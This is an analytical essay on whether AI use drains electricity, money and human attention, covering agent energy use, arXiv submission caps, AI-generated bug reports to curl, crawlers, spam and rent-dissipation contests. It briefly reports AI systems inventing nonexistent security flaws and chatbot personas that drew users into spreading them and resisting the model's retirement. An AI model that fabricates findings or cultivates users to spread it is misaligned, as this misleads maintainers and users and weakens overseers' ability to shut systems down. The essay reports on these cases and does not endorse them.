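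### Spending and commitments

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production.

The AI companies that use these data centres have also made large spending commitments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

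The true amount could be higher or lower. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the original total depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments.

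Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the company would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the payments due for computing it has already ordered, so it needs to keep growing just to make those payments.

These sums are a poor guide to the resources AI uses. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the technology companies' investment would count some servers twice, because cloud companies buy servers and Anthropic pays to use them. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which used no electricity or machines.

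Long commitments weaken the argument that markets correct waste. Suppose a company must pay $1 million a month for servers until its contract ends, whether or not it uses them. It may as well run a job worth $10 on an idle server, even though it would never have rented the server for jobs like that.

### Where a coding agent's energy goes

A chatbot uses very little energy per answer. Bahi's database of 134 published estimates gives a typical figure of 0.34 watt-hours for a short answer. An agent uses far more, because a single request can start dozens of rounds of work.

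Over eight weeks in 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather typed 1,138 requests into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes his analysis of the logs, which found that the requests led to more than 14,000 calls to a model and the processing of 3.2 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). Hausfather estimates that this used about 170 kilowatt-hours of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330. The central estimate is about 150 watt-hours per request, roughly 600 times as much as a typical chatbot question uses.

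About 96% of the tokens were material that the agent had already read. A share this high is normal in a long job, because the model re-reads everything so far at each step. Suppose a job has 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. The agent handles 100,000 new tokens but re-reads 4.95 million old ones, which is 98% of the total. If the job takes twice as many steps, the re-reading roughly quadruples.

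Re-reading accounts for a smaller share of the energy than of the tokens, because the computer has stored the results of its earlier calculations. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy per million tokens from Anthropic's prices and other published estimates: 39 Wh for re-reading, 390 Wh for new input and 1,950 Wh for output. At these rates, Hausfather's tokens would have used about 190 kWh, with 63% going to re-reading, 24% to new input and 13% to output. AI companies don't publish how much energy re-reading uses. Hausfather considered values from 1% to 25% of the energy used per token of new input, which would put re-reading's share of the total between about 15% and 81%.

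Bahi calls the figures for agents the least certain in the database because they describe only two people's work. Couch's typical session used 41 Wh, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh and often involved large data analyses. Claude helped with Hausfather's calculations and at first doubled the token count by counting two copies of the same files. Hausfather caught the mistake only because the numbers seemed too high.

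Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten such tasks a day, the average power demand would be about 63 gigawatts, close to that of all the world's data centres in 2026. The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it ignores efficiency gains. Google reports that the energy used by its typical text request fell 33-fold in one year. Total use has still risen, because people use more computing when it gets cheaper. The extra use isn't necessarily wasteful, but lower costs make less valuable jobs worth running. For example, a job worth one cent becomes worth running when its cost falls from two cents to half a cent.

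### Agents that use 136 times as much energy

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025) compares agents with chatbots under more controlled conditions. The researchers built agents on a small and a large version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and gave them questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. One agent, Reflexion, reviews its failed attempts and tries again, while the other, LATS, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The agents used between 62 and 136 times as much energy per question as the same models used for an ordinary chatbot reply.

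| Agent and model | Correct answers | Energy per question | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, small model | 38% | 42 Wh | 109 Wh |
| LATS, small model | 80% | 23 Wh | 28 Wh |
| Reflexion, large model | 67% | 348 Wh | 520 Wh |
| LATS, large model | 82% | 158 Wh | 193 Wh |

Reflexion on the large model has the highest multiple, 136. It used 15 times as much energy as LATS on the small model and got fewer answers right. Reflexion's accuracy at first rose by four points with about nine more seconds of work per question, but the same gain later took about 270 seconds.

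These multiples probably overstate what agents cost in practice. The researchers chose each agent's most accurate settings, which tend to be expensive, and left out the savings companies make by processing many requests together. The chatbot replies came from ordinary conversations rather than the test the agents took, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the agents' answers were.

### Overhead and useless output

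The 96% and the factor of 136 measure overhead, which is what a system uses on the way to a result, not waste. Whether a system drains resources depends on how much people value the result. An agent might re-read its files 40 times before fixing a billing error that was overcharging 10,000 customers. Nearly all of its tokens went to overhead, but the customers are better off. Another agent might write a weekly report in one pass with almost no overhead, but all of the electricity it used is wasted if nobody opens the report.

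Overhead is waste only if a method using fewer resources would have done the same job. By that standard, about 93% of the energy Reflexion used on the large model was avoidable, although finding that out required running the experiment.

People may also disagree about which results are useless. Hausfather advises against frivolous uses, such as setting five agents to work on a bar bet, and jokingly counts the axolotl-themed games he made with his daughter among them. If they enjoyed the games, the electricity was not wasted by this report's definition.

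### When a company rewards spending

A company whose agents cost more than its staff may still be getting good value. Suppose ten programmers earn $2 million a year in total and their agents cost $3 million. If the same software would have taken 40 programmers without agents, at a cost of $8 million, the company has saved $3 million.

The spending is more suspicious if the company rewards it for its own sake. Suppose a manager who wants everyone to learn the new tools publishes a ranking of employees by how many tokens they use. Someone near the bottom can climb the ranking by having ten agents rewrite old documentation all night. Christiano worried that goals that are easy to measure would replace the real ones, and here the easy measure is resource use. The waste would continue as long as the ranking did, even if every agent stopped when told to.

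Some heavy users may already be cutting back. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) describes payment data from more than 85,000 American businesses, in which spending by the top 1% of AI buyers peaked in July 2026. Under the market argument, we would expect this if companies had noticed that they were paying for useless work. But spending could also have stalled because companies negotiated discounts or switched to cheaper models, and dollar totals don't show which jobs they stopped running.

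### Signs of a return

Some of what AI produces is clearly valuable, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. But AI's best results are a tiny and unusual sample of what it does.

Growing use is broader evidence that AI gives something back. According to the IEA, the main AI providers reported about three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. People who keep paying for something usually benefit from it. Continued spending is weaker evidence of benefit when buyers can't judge the quality of the work, or when each company buys agents only because its rivals have them.

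If AI were making the whole economy more productive, output per hour should eventually rise faster. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, so it can't settle whether AI is raising productivity.

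GDP includes some spending on useless computing but not all of it. If a company pays $1 million for AI agents that achieve nothing, the AI provider's output rises by $1 million, but the company's own output falls by the same amount because statisticians subtract what a business buys from what it sells. The useless work therefore adds nothing to GDP. A new data centre, however, counts as output when builders finish it, even if its servers never do anything useful.

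The most pessimistic evidence comes from company profits. *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, an October 2026 note from the investment firm Apollo, concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, had already made a similar point about profit margins, the share of sales that companies keep as profit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that margins had risen from about 15% to 25% in three years at the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies but had stayed at around 10% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

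Profit margins can stay flat whether AI brings a large benefit or drains resources. Suppose every company in an industry spends $90 to make a product and sells it for $100. If AI reduces the cost to $81 and competition brings the price down to $90, the margin is still 10%, but customers save $10. If the companies instead buy agents that merely cancel one another out, the cost might rise to $99 and the price to $110. The margin is again 10%, but customers pay $10 more for the same product.

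The benefits may also take time to appear. In a February note that Fortune (2026) reported, Slok recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark in the 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Slok thought AI might follow the same path, but said it also might not.

### Measuring the share that yields nothing

None of these figures measures the share of AI activity that yields nothing. If the share is 5%, AI-focused data centres wasted about 8 TWh in 2025, and if it is 50%, about 78 TWh. Even the higher figure is only about 0.25% of the world's electricity.

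Researchers could estimate the share by taking a sample of AI jobs and finding out what became of each. The result should give more weight to jobs that use more energy:

wasted share = Σ*eᵢzᵢ* / Σ*eᵢ*

Here *eᵢ* is the energy that job *i* uses, and *zᵢ* is 1 if the job yields nothing people value and 0 otherwise. Suppose 900 chatbot answers use 1 Wh each and 100 agent tasks use 150 Wh each. If 270 of the answers and ten of the tasks are useless, 28% of the jobs are useless, but they use only 11% of the energy.

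A simple way to weight jobs by energy use is to make each job's chance of selection proportional to the energy it uses, so that a 150 Wh task is 150 times as likely to be sampled as a 1 Wh answer. The proportion of useless jobs in the sample is then an estimate of the share of energy wasted. If 20% of a 2,000-job sample were useless, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

Judging whether a job was useless is hard. Computer records can show whether anyone opened a report, but not whether they learned anything from it. Researchers could ask the person who requested the work a few months later, when some hidden faults would have appeared. They should also ask what the person knew at the start, because a reasonable attempt that fails is not a drain.

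For agents that run continuously, an experiment would be more reliable than people's judgements. A company could pause a random half of its agents for a month and see whether anyone noticed or any business result changed, which would soon reveal any forgotten agents.

But this experiment would miss waste caused by rivalry. If one of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example paused its agent, it would lose business to its competitors and conclude that the agent was worth the money. To detect the waste, researchers would have to pause every company's agents in some markets and compare them with markets where the agents kept running. Few companies would volunteer for that, so a regulator might have to organise it. A long outage at an AI provider could be a rough substitute if it affected all the companies in some markets and none in others.

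A first attempt could be much simpler. Hausfather already had a record of every request and the tokens it used. If he had also noted whether he used each result, he could have made a rough estimate of how much energy was wasted. A few hundred volunteers with different jobs could keep the same kind of record. They would need to record the burden on other people separately, because a request that uses 150 Wh might produce a worthless paper that takes a journal's reviewer a whole day to read.

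## Human attention as the scarce resource

The electricity that an agent uses to write a worthless paper may cost about three cents, while the reviewer loses a day's work.

Human attention is harder to increase than the supply of electricity. When electricity runs short, its price rises and companies build power stations, but nobody can add hours to the day. An organisation that needs more readers has to take them away from other work. It can't quickly hire many new ones, because people need years of training before they can judge a paper on number theory or a flaw in security software. People also pay for the electricity they use, whereas the sender of a text pays nothing for the time others spend reading it.

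### What a cheap text costs its readers

Suppose a text costs one cent to make and takes ten minutes to judge. A thousand texts cost the sender $10 and take readers 167 hours to judge, about a month of full-time work. The sender profits if the batch earns more than $10, so the market won't stop this. Unlike buyers of counterfeit utility, the readers didn't choose to buy anything, which puts them in a worse position.

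Readers can protect themselves by refusing to read. If ten minutes of a reader's time is worth $5 and a good text is worth $50, reading is worthwhile as long as at least one text in ten is good. If fewer are good, a sensible reader stops, which saves time but loses the good texts too. But for someone who would lose $50,000 by missing a good text, reading is worthwhile even when only one in 10,000 is good, and finding that one takes nearly 1,700 hours. A flood of easily produced text is therefore worst for people whose job is to catch something rare and important.

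### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen what they send. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by about 40% a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026.

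AI is not responsible for all of the other 15,700, and many of them may be good papers, since AI also speeds up good research. But people have to process all of them. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. If each submission took ten minutes to screen, the month's total would occupy 42 people full-time.

On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at them too. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its procedures. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports arXiv's complaints about "thin" papers of narrow scope and "salami" papers, which slice one study into several.

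Submissions still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is a short test, but the cap's effect is likely to be small because it changes nothing for people who would have submitted only one or two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five colleagues who did this could still post ten joint papers a month.

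Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of published science depend on how much time moderators have, rather than on how much science people are doing. (Avasthi discloses that Claude organised the post from a rant.) That is a fair description of the cap, which treats a careful, prolific researcher the same as someone who posts filler. But arXiv can enforce the cap without reading anything, whereas enforcing a rule about quality takes some of the attention the rule is supposed to protect. Cole (2026) reported that in May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for researchers who submit AI slop, meaning careless machine-written work. A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could apply such rules to so many papers.

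SocArXiv, a similar archive for social science, tried a cruder remedy. For about three months from November 2025, it stopped accepting most papers about AI, whether a person or an AI had written them. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give the archive time to write a policy.

### Bug reports that are mostly right

The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. It has about 30 billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions, so a serious flaw could affect almost everyone. Seven experienced maintainers judge the reports of possible security flaws. Curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that in September 2025 they were receiving three or four reports a week, and that each took from hours to several days and usually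 involved several people.

Many reports at that time described problems that AI had invented. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. The Linux news site LWN lists the remedies he tried. A form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In early 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. This had a drawback, because AI had also helped people find real problems. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, by mjtsai, quotes a news report that mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

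In March 2026 the invented reports almost disappeared, and the share that maintainers confirmed as security flaws returned to about 15%, its level before the slop, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better AI models and the end of the rewards could both explain this. But the number of reports kept rising. By May more than one arrived each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. In one week of October, about ten arrived each day, according to his weekly email of October 24, 2026. If a report takes four hours of work in total, ten a day would keep five of the seven maintainers busy full-time.

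Accurate reports can take more time than false ones, because a maintainer can dismiss an obvious invention quickly but has to understand a real problem. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed security flaws in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
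| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last report would have created the flaw the report described. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs still needed attention.

These reports don't clearly meet the second condition for a resource-draining failure, that the activity produces little or nothing people value. Forty-one of the 45 identified something to fix, and the fixes improved curl. But most concerned problems that no user had run into. AI systems try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, and Stenberg thinks that treating the results as security flaws often protects nobody. Whether the reports were a good use of the maintainers' time depends on what they would otherwise have done with it.

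They also can't ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg responds to people who suggest this by saying that a real flaw is just as dangerous if AI found it. The people who receive the reports therefore have to keep reading them, even when very few are important.

Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security has an interest in making rival tools look expensive. A sensible team would start with the 1,000 findings marked as severe, but even those would cost about $36,000 to review. A business that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the review, so it can decide not to run the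 next scan, while curl's maintainers can't stop strangers from scanning theirs.

Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of reports in recent years were rated below "high". Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The project has also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. Like arXiv's cap, this limit takes almost no effort to apply.

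### Crawlers and the engineers who block them

Some AI systems burden people without sending them anything to read. For example, programs called crawlers copy web pages, often to train AI models or answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that the bandwidth used by Wikipedia and its sister projects has grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

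Bots cost more to serve than people do. Many people read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of those pages in data centres near readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which its main data centres must supply. A Wikimedia post republished in The Signpost (2025) found that bots accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic. They made only about 35% of page views, according to a passage from the post quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*. By these figures, a bot's page view generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

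Most of this burden falls on machines, which Wikimedia can buy more of, but its engineers also have to spend attention on blocking crawlers before they slow the site down for readers. The burden may have grown since. In October 2026 the foundation said that agents it linked to OpenAI had scanned millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its search services. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that Wikimedia thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May.

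Small sites have fewer engineers to spare. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a year that the owner of a database of charitable donors spent fighting bots. The owner counted 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person. One company's crawler read 117,000 pages a day without ever sending the site a visitor. The copied pages may still be useful to people who ask a chatbot about donors, but the site's owner pays for the traffic and gets nothing back, so the complaint is more about who benefits than about waste.

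### Poor work from colleagues

AI can also shift work from one employee to another. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a 2025 article in Harvard Business Review, defines *workslop* as AI-made documents that look like good work but don't help with the task. Researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time American office workers. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

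The survey is much weaker evidence than curl's records. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced a document and remember how long they had spent dealing with it. Colleagues wrote bad reports before AI too, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. BetterUp also sells services to companies that want their staff to work better. Most importantly, the $9 million figure excludes any time the senders saved. If AI saves someone three hours of writing and a colleague spends two hours deciphering the result, the company still saves an hour.

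Workslop is easier to correct than a flood of reports from strangers, because the same employer pays the sender and the reader. A manager who sees a team spending hours repairing AI-written documents has a financial reason to intervene. The recipient can also complain to the sender in person.

### What filters did to spam

Email had the same problem long before AI could write. Spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, according to *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012). Spam thus cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. An earlier version, *The Economics of Spam: Externalities, Market Institutions, and Strategic Games* (Reiley and Rao, 2012), calculates that this ratio is three times as high as for car theft and at least 100 times as high as for pollution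 from cars.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that each spam message that gets past the filters takes five seconds to delete and that people's time is worth $25 an hour, so each message costs about 3.5 cents. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) questions this calculation, arguing that few people could have done anything useful with those five seconds. If deleting a message takes two seconds, the cost drops to 1.4 cents. But the $20 billion covers only the United States, while the $200 million is worldwide, so the true ratio could be higher.

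Filters are the main reason spam didn't make email useless. Rao and Reiley note that spam would have cost much more if companies had not invested in them. Google says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam and other malicious messages. Besides saving readers' time, a filter raises the sender's cost of reaching each reader. If it stops 999 of every 1,000 texts, a sender who pays one cent per text has to spend $10 to reach one reader, so texts that earn less than that per reader are no longer worth sending.

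One downside of spam filtering is that large email providers can do it more cheaply than small ones, which Reiley and Rao think helped a few companies dominate email.

Filters worked so well partly because spammers sent nearly identical messages to millions of people, almost none of whom wanted them, which made spam easy to recognise. AI can make every text different, and curl's experience shows that many may be correct. A filter that deleted 99.9% of curl's reports would delete nearly all those describing real security flaws. To sort such reports, a filter has to judge how important each one is, which Stenberg says AI systems still do badly.

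### Personas that users repost

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes chatbots that seemed to recruit people to spread them. During long conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chatbot would take on a mystical personality, often with a name and a fondness for spirals. Some users came to believe they had awakened a conscious being. They posted its manifestos on Reddit, set up online communities for it, and shared "seeds", prompts that other people could paste into a chatbot to produce a similar personality. Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they spread through their users' efforts and sometimes harm those users.

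The posts are real and strikingly similar across many users, but the explanation is much less certain. Lopez found the cases by searching public posts, so people who had such a conversation and then lost interest would not appear. The sample can't show how common the personas were or how much harm they did. People might also have copied the style from one another, as members of online communities often do. A persona can also spread without any plan, because selection favours those that happen to get copied, as it does with self-promoting machines.

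As a resource-draining failure, the case falls short on scale, because it mainly affected the users and those close to them. The value of the conversations is disputed, since many users treasured them but some might later regret the hours they spent. Control is the most interesting condition, because a persona can't stop a company from retiring the model it runs on, but its users can copy the prompts to another model or campaign to keep the old one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Most of them probably just liked the model, but the episode shows how a system that never resists shutdown could be hard to switch off because people defend it.

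### Attention that AI saves

AI also saves people time, and it may save more than it wastes. An assistant can summarise a long report, answer routine messages or discard useless ones, so AI can help people deal with the volume of material it produces.

There is good evidence that AI assistants save individual workers time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a 2025 field experiment covering 7,137 people at 66 companies, gave randomly chosen office workers an AI tool built into their email and documents. Those who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. Random selection makes this result far more reliable than the workslop survey. But the experiment measured only the users' own time, so it could miss extra work for people outside the companies who received longer or more careless messages.

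Senders can also respond to filters by producing more texts. Suppose an AI filter examines the thousand texts from the earlier example for a cent each and rejects 95% of them. The readers now need about eight hours instead of 167. If the senders then produce 20 times as many texts, the readers are back to 167 hours. But this raises the senders' bill from $10 to $200, so many will give up unless the texts earn more than that. Filters therefore work best against senders who gain little from each text, such as spammers, and less well against a researcher who might win a job by publishing one more paper.

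A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, argued in a comment on *High-Quality Chaos* that the flood of AI-found bugs should subside as developers fix the existing ones. Some of these bugs had been there for more than ten years. Fixing them takes time now but should save time later, because there will be fewer urgent repairs and fewer arguments with the people who report bugs. Another commenter objected that developers will keep adding new bugs. A third replied that developers can run the same AI checks before release and catch those bugs before anyone else has to report them.

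Curl already uses AI tools to analyse its code and review changes, and Stenberg predicts in his slides that the wave of reports will probably slow eventually. The HAProxy developer expected the extra work to last weeks or months. Six months after that comment, curl's maintainers were receiving more reports than ever.

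## Would people notice and stop a growing drain?

Curl's maintainers know exactly what is using up their time, but the reports keep coming. A drain on the electricity or money that whole countries depend on could become a lasting catastrophe if it also continued after people noticed it. Carlsmith expects people to end any harm that doesn't actively resist being stopped before it gets that far.

### From half a percent to half

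AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. Suppose that a drain would count as a catastrophe once it took 50%, because everyone else would then have to manage on about half of today's supply. The share would have to grow a hundredfold, which takes

log₂(50 / 0.5) ≈ 6.6

doublings. The IEA's forecast implies that the share will triple in five years. At that rate it would reach half in about 21 years. If AI's electricity use instead kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, and the world's total supply stayed the same, it would take about 11 years.

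Half is a rough threshold, because if power companies doubled the world's supply, AI could take half of it and leave everyone else with as much as they have now. A single country could also get into trouble much sooner than the world as a whole. Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and that share would reach half after three and a half doublings.

Several checks would have to fail for AI's electricity use to grow a hundredfold. Users who get little from their computing would have to keep buying it as power prices rose. Budgets would have to cover about 15,500 TWh a year, which would cost $1.55 trillion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the largest technology companies' investment also grew a hundredfold, from $700 billion to $70 trillion a year, it would exceed half of what the world economy now produces, although cheaper equipment would reduce that. Local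 authorities would have to keep granting permits for land, buildings and power lines. Voters would have to accept the bills, or politicians would have to ignore their objections.

Prices and budgets are much less effective against a contest like the one between the 1,000 companies, whose spending on agents cancels out.

### Contests in which nobody is mistaken

Suppose *n* companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of everything the companies spend. This is a standard model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. If one company spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, that company's expected profit is

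*Vx*/*X* − *x*

The company keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar. An extra dollar is worth *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*², so the company stops where this equals 1. If the companies are all alike, *X* is *nx*, and each one spends

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

Together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Economists call this *rent dissipation*, the spending of a prize's value on the contest to win it.

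| Rivals for a $100 million prize | Each spends | All spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million |
| 100 | $0.99 million | $99 million |

Suppose ten rival companies each spend $9 million for a one-in-ten chance at a $100 million prize, so each expects to gain $1 million. If all ten halved their spending, their odds would stay the same and each would expect to gain $5.5 million. But if only one company halved its spending, its chance of winning would fall to about 5.3% and its expected gain to about $760,000. So none of them cuts back, even though they all fully understand the situation.

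Other rules can make the waste larger or smaller. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), even two rivals together spend the full value of the prize if doubling a company's spending makes it four times as strong a competitor. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that total spending stays below the value of the prize when the contest is a series of battles, although it can come close if the series is long.

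Technology that makes an action easier does not necessarily reduce waste. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies people who spend effort or money on actions that prove their ability. In one version of its model, the wasted share is again (*n* − 1)/*n*. Under its main assumptions, making the action easier or harder leaves the wasted share unchanged, because people do more or less of it in response.

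### Bitcoin mining and China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the largest contest of this kind that runs on computers. Miners use their machines to guess the solution to a puzzle, and the first to find it adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's shared record and receives new bitcoins. As Arnosti and Weinberg explain in *Bitcoin* (2018), the software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Doubling the number of machines therefore doesn't process more transactions, but it does make the record more expensive to attack. Bitcoin owners value this protection, so mining is a disputed example of a resource drain.

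Anyone can become a miner. As *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) describes, machines therefore join while mining is profitable and leave when it isn't, so in the long run miners' costs equal their revenue. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) notes that miners with lower costs than their rivals still make a profit. Gans and Gandal (2019), in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, conclude that cheaper electricity doesn't reduce total spending, because it attracts more miners.

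In one example, bitcoin miners earn a reward of 12.5 bitcoins worth $10,000 each, or $125,000, every ten minutes. If electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 2.5 million kilowatt-hours, or 131 TWh over a year. Miners would lose money if they used more than this, and in practice they can afford less because they must also pay for machines. At 10 cents, the limit falls to 66 TWh. A tax on electricity can therefore halve this kind of drain on power even if miners spend as much as before, and the government can use the revenue for something people want.

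The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimated that bitcoin used 138 TWh a year in mid-2024, or 0.54% of the world's electricity. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, writes that this figure has barely moved in years, that AI has caught up with it, and that nothing limits AI's growth. But a preliminary Cambridge estimate, reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, puts bitcoin's use at about 190 TWh a year in December 2025. That estimate relies largely on a survey of companies with a little more than half of the world's mining power. If it is right, bitcoin's electricity use is less stable than van Rooyen suggests. Bitcoin's rules limit the number of new coins but not their price, and a higher price can lead miners to use more electricity.

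China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's mining power fell by 38% that month, roughly China's previous share. Much of it soon reappeared elsewhere. Between April and August, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the total had almost fully recovered by late December and reached a record in February 2022. The ban removed many miners but not the reward for mining, so others had good reason to replace them.

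### Races worth two pounds each

Stock traders compete on speed in a similar way. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers on other exchanges are out of date for an instant. Fast traders race to accept those offers before whoever made them can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, analysed nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest British companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2.

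Firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and even space on exchanges' rooftops to win these races. Reacting to public news a few millionths of a second sooner doesn't help ordinary investors, who lose about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. About $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets.

That is the size of the prize, and the study doesn't measure what firms spend to win it. Six firms won more than 80% of the races. If they were equally matched and Tullock's model applied, they would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion a year. That would be a large waste, but the race can't ruin a country however long it lasts, because firms that expect a profit won't together spend more than the prize.

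### When AI raises the prize

A worthless contest could use half of the world's electricity only if the prize were worth more than the $1.55 trillion a year the power would cost. Few prizes are that large today, but AI might create one, because the rivals' spending could make the prize bigger.

Suppose every dollar the rivals spend adds *g* dollars to the prize. Each dollar then effectively costs them only 1 − *g*, and total spending becomes

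*V*(*n* − 1) / *n*(1 − *g*)

With ten rivals and a prize that starts at $100 million, spending rises from $90 million to $180 million if *g* is 0.5, and to $900 million if *g* is 0.9. Spending is still limited by the prize, but the prize now grows with it, to $190 million in the first case and $910 million in the second.

This extra spending can be wasted if the prize grows because the winner can take more from everyone else, but not if it grows because better AI produces new medicines or cheaper food. A company with slightly better agents might once have won customers from a few direct competitors. If AI can do any job, the same lead could win it customers in every industry, so companies would spend far more competing, even though the contest still only moved business from one company to another.

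In a military rivalry, governments compete to avoid defeat, and they rarely put a monetary value on that. If one country doubles the computing power behind its weapons, defeat becomes more likely and more dangerous for the other, which then has a reason to double its own. The balance between them may then be the same as before. Their spending might even exceed any sensible estimate of what avoiding defeat is worth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes contests in which the total cost exceeds the rewards once the rewards are large enough. A company that expected to lose money could drop out, but a government might not believe it had that choice.

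### Harm that is hard to see

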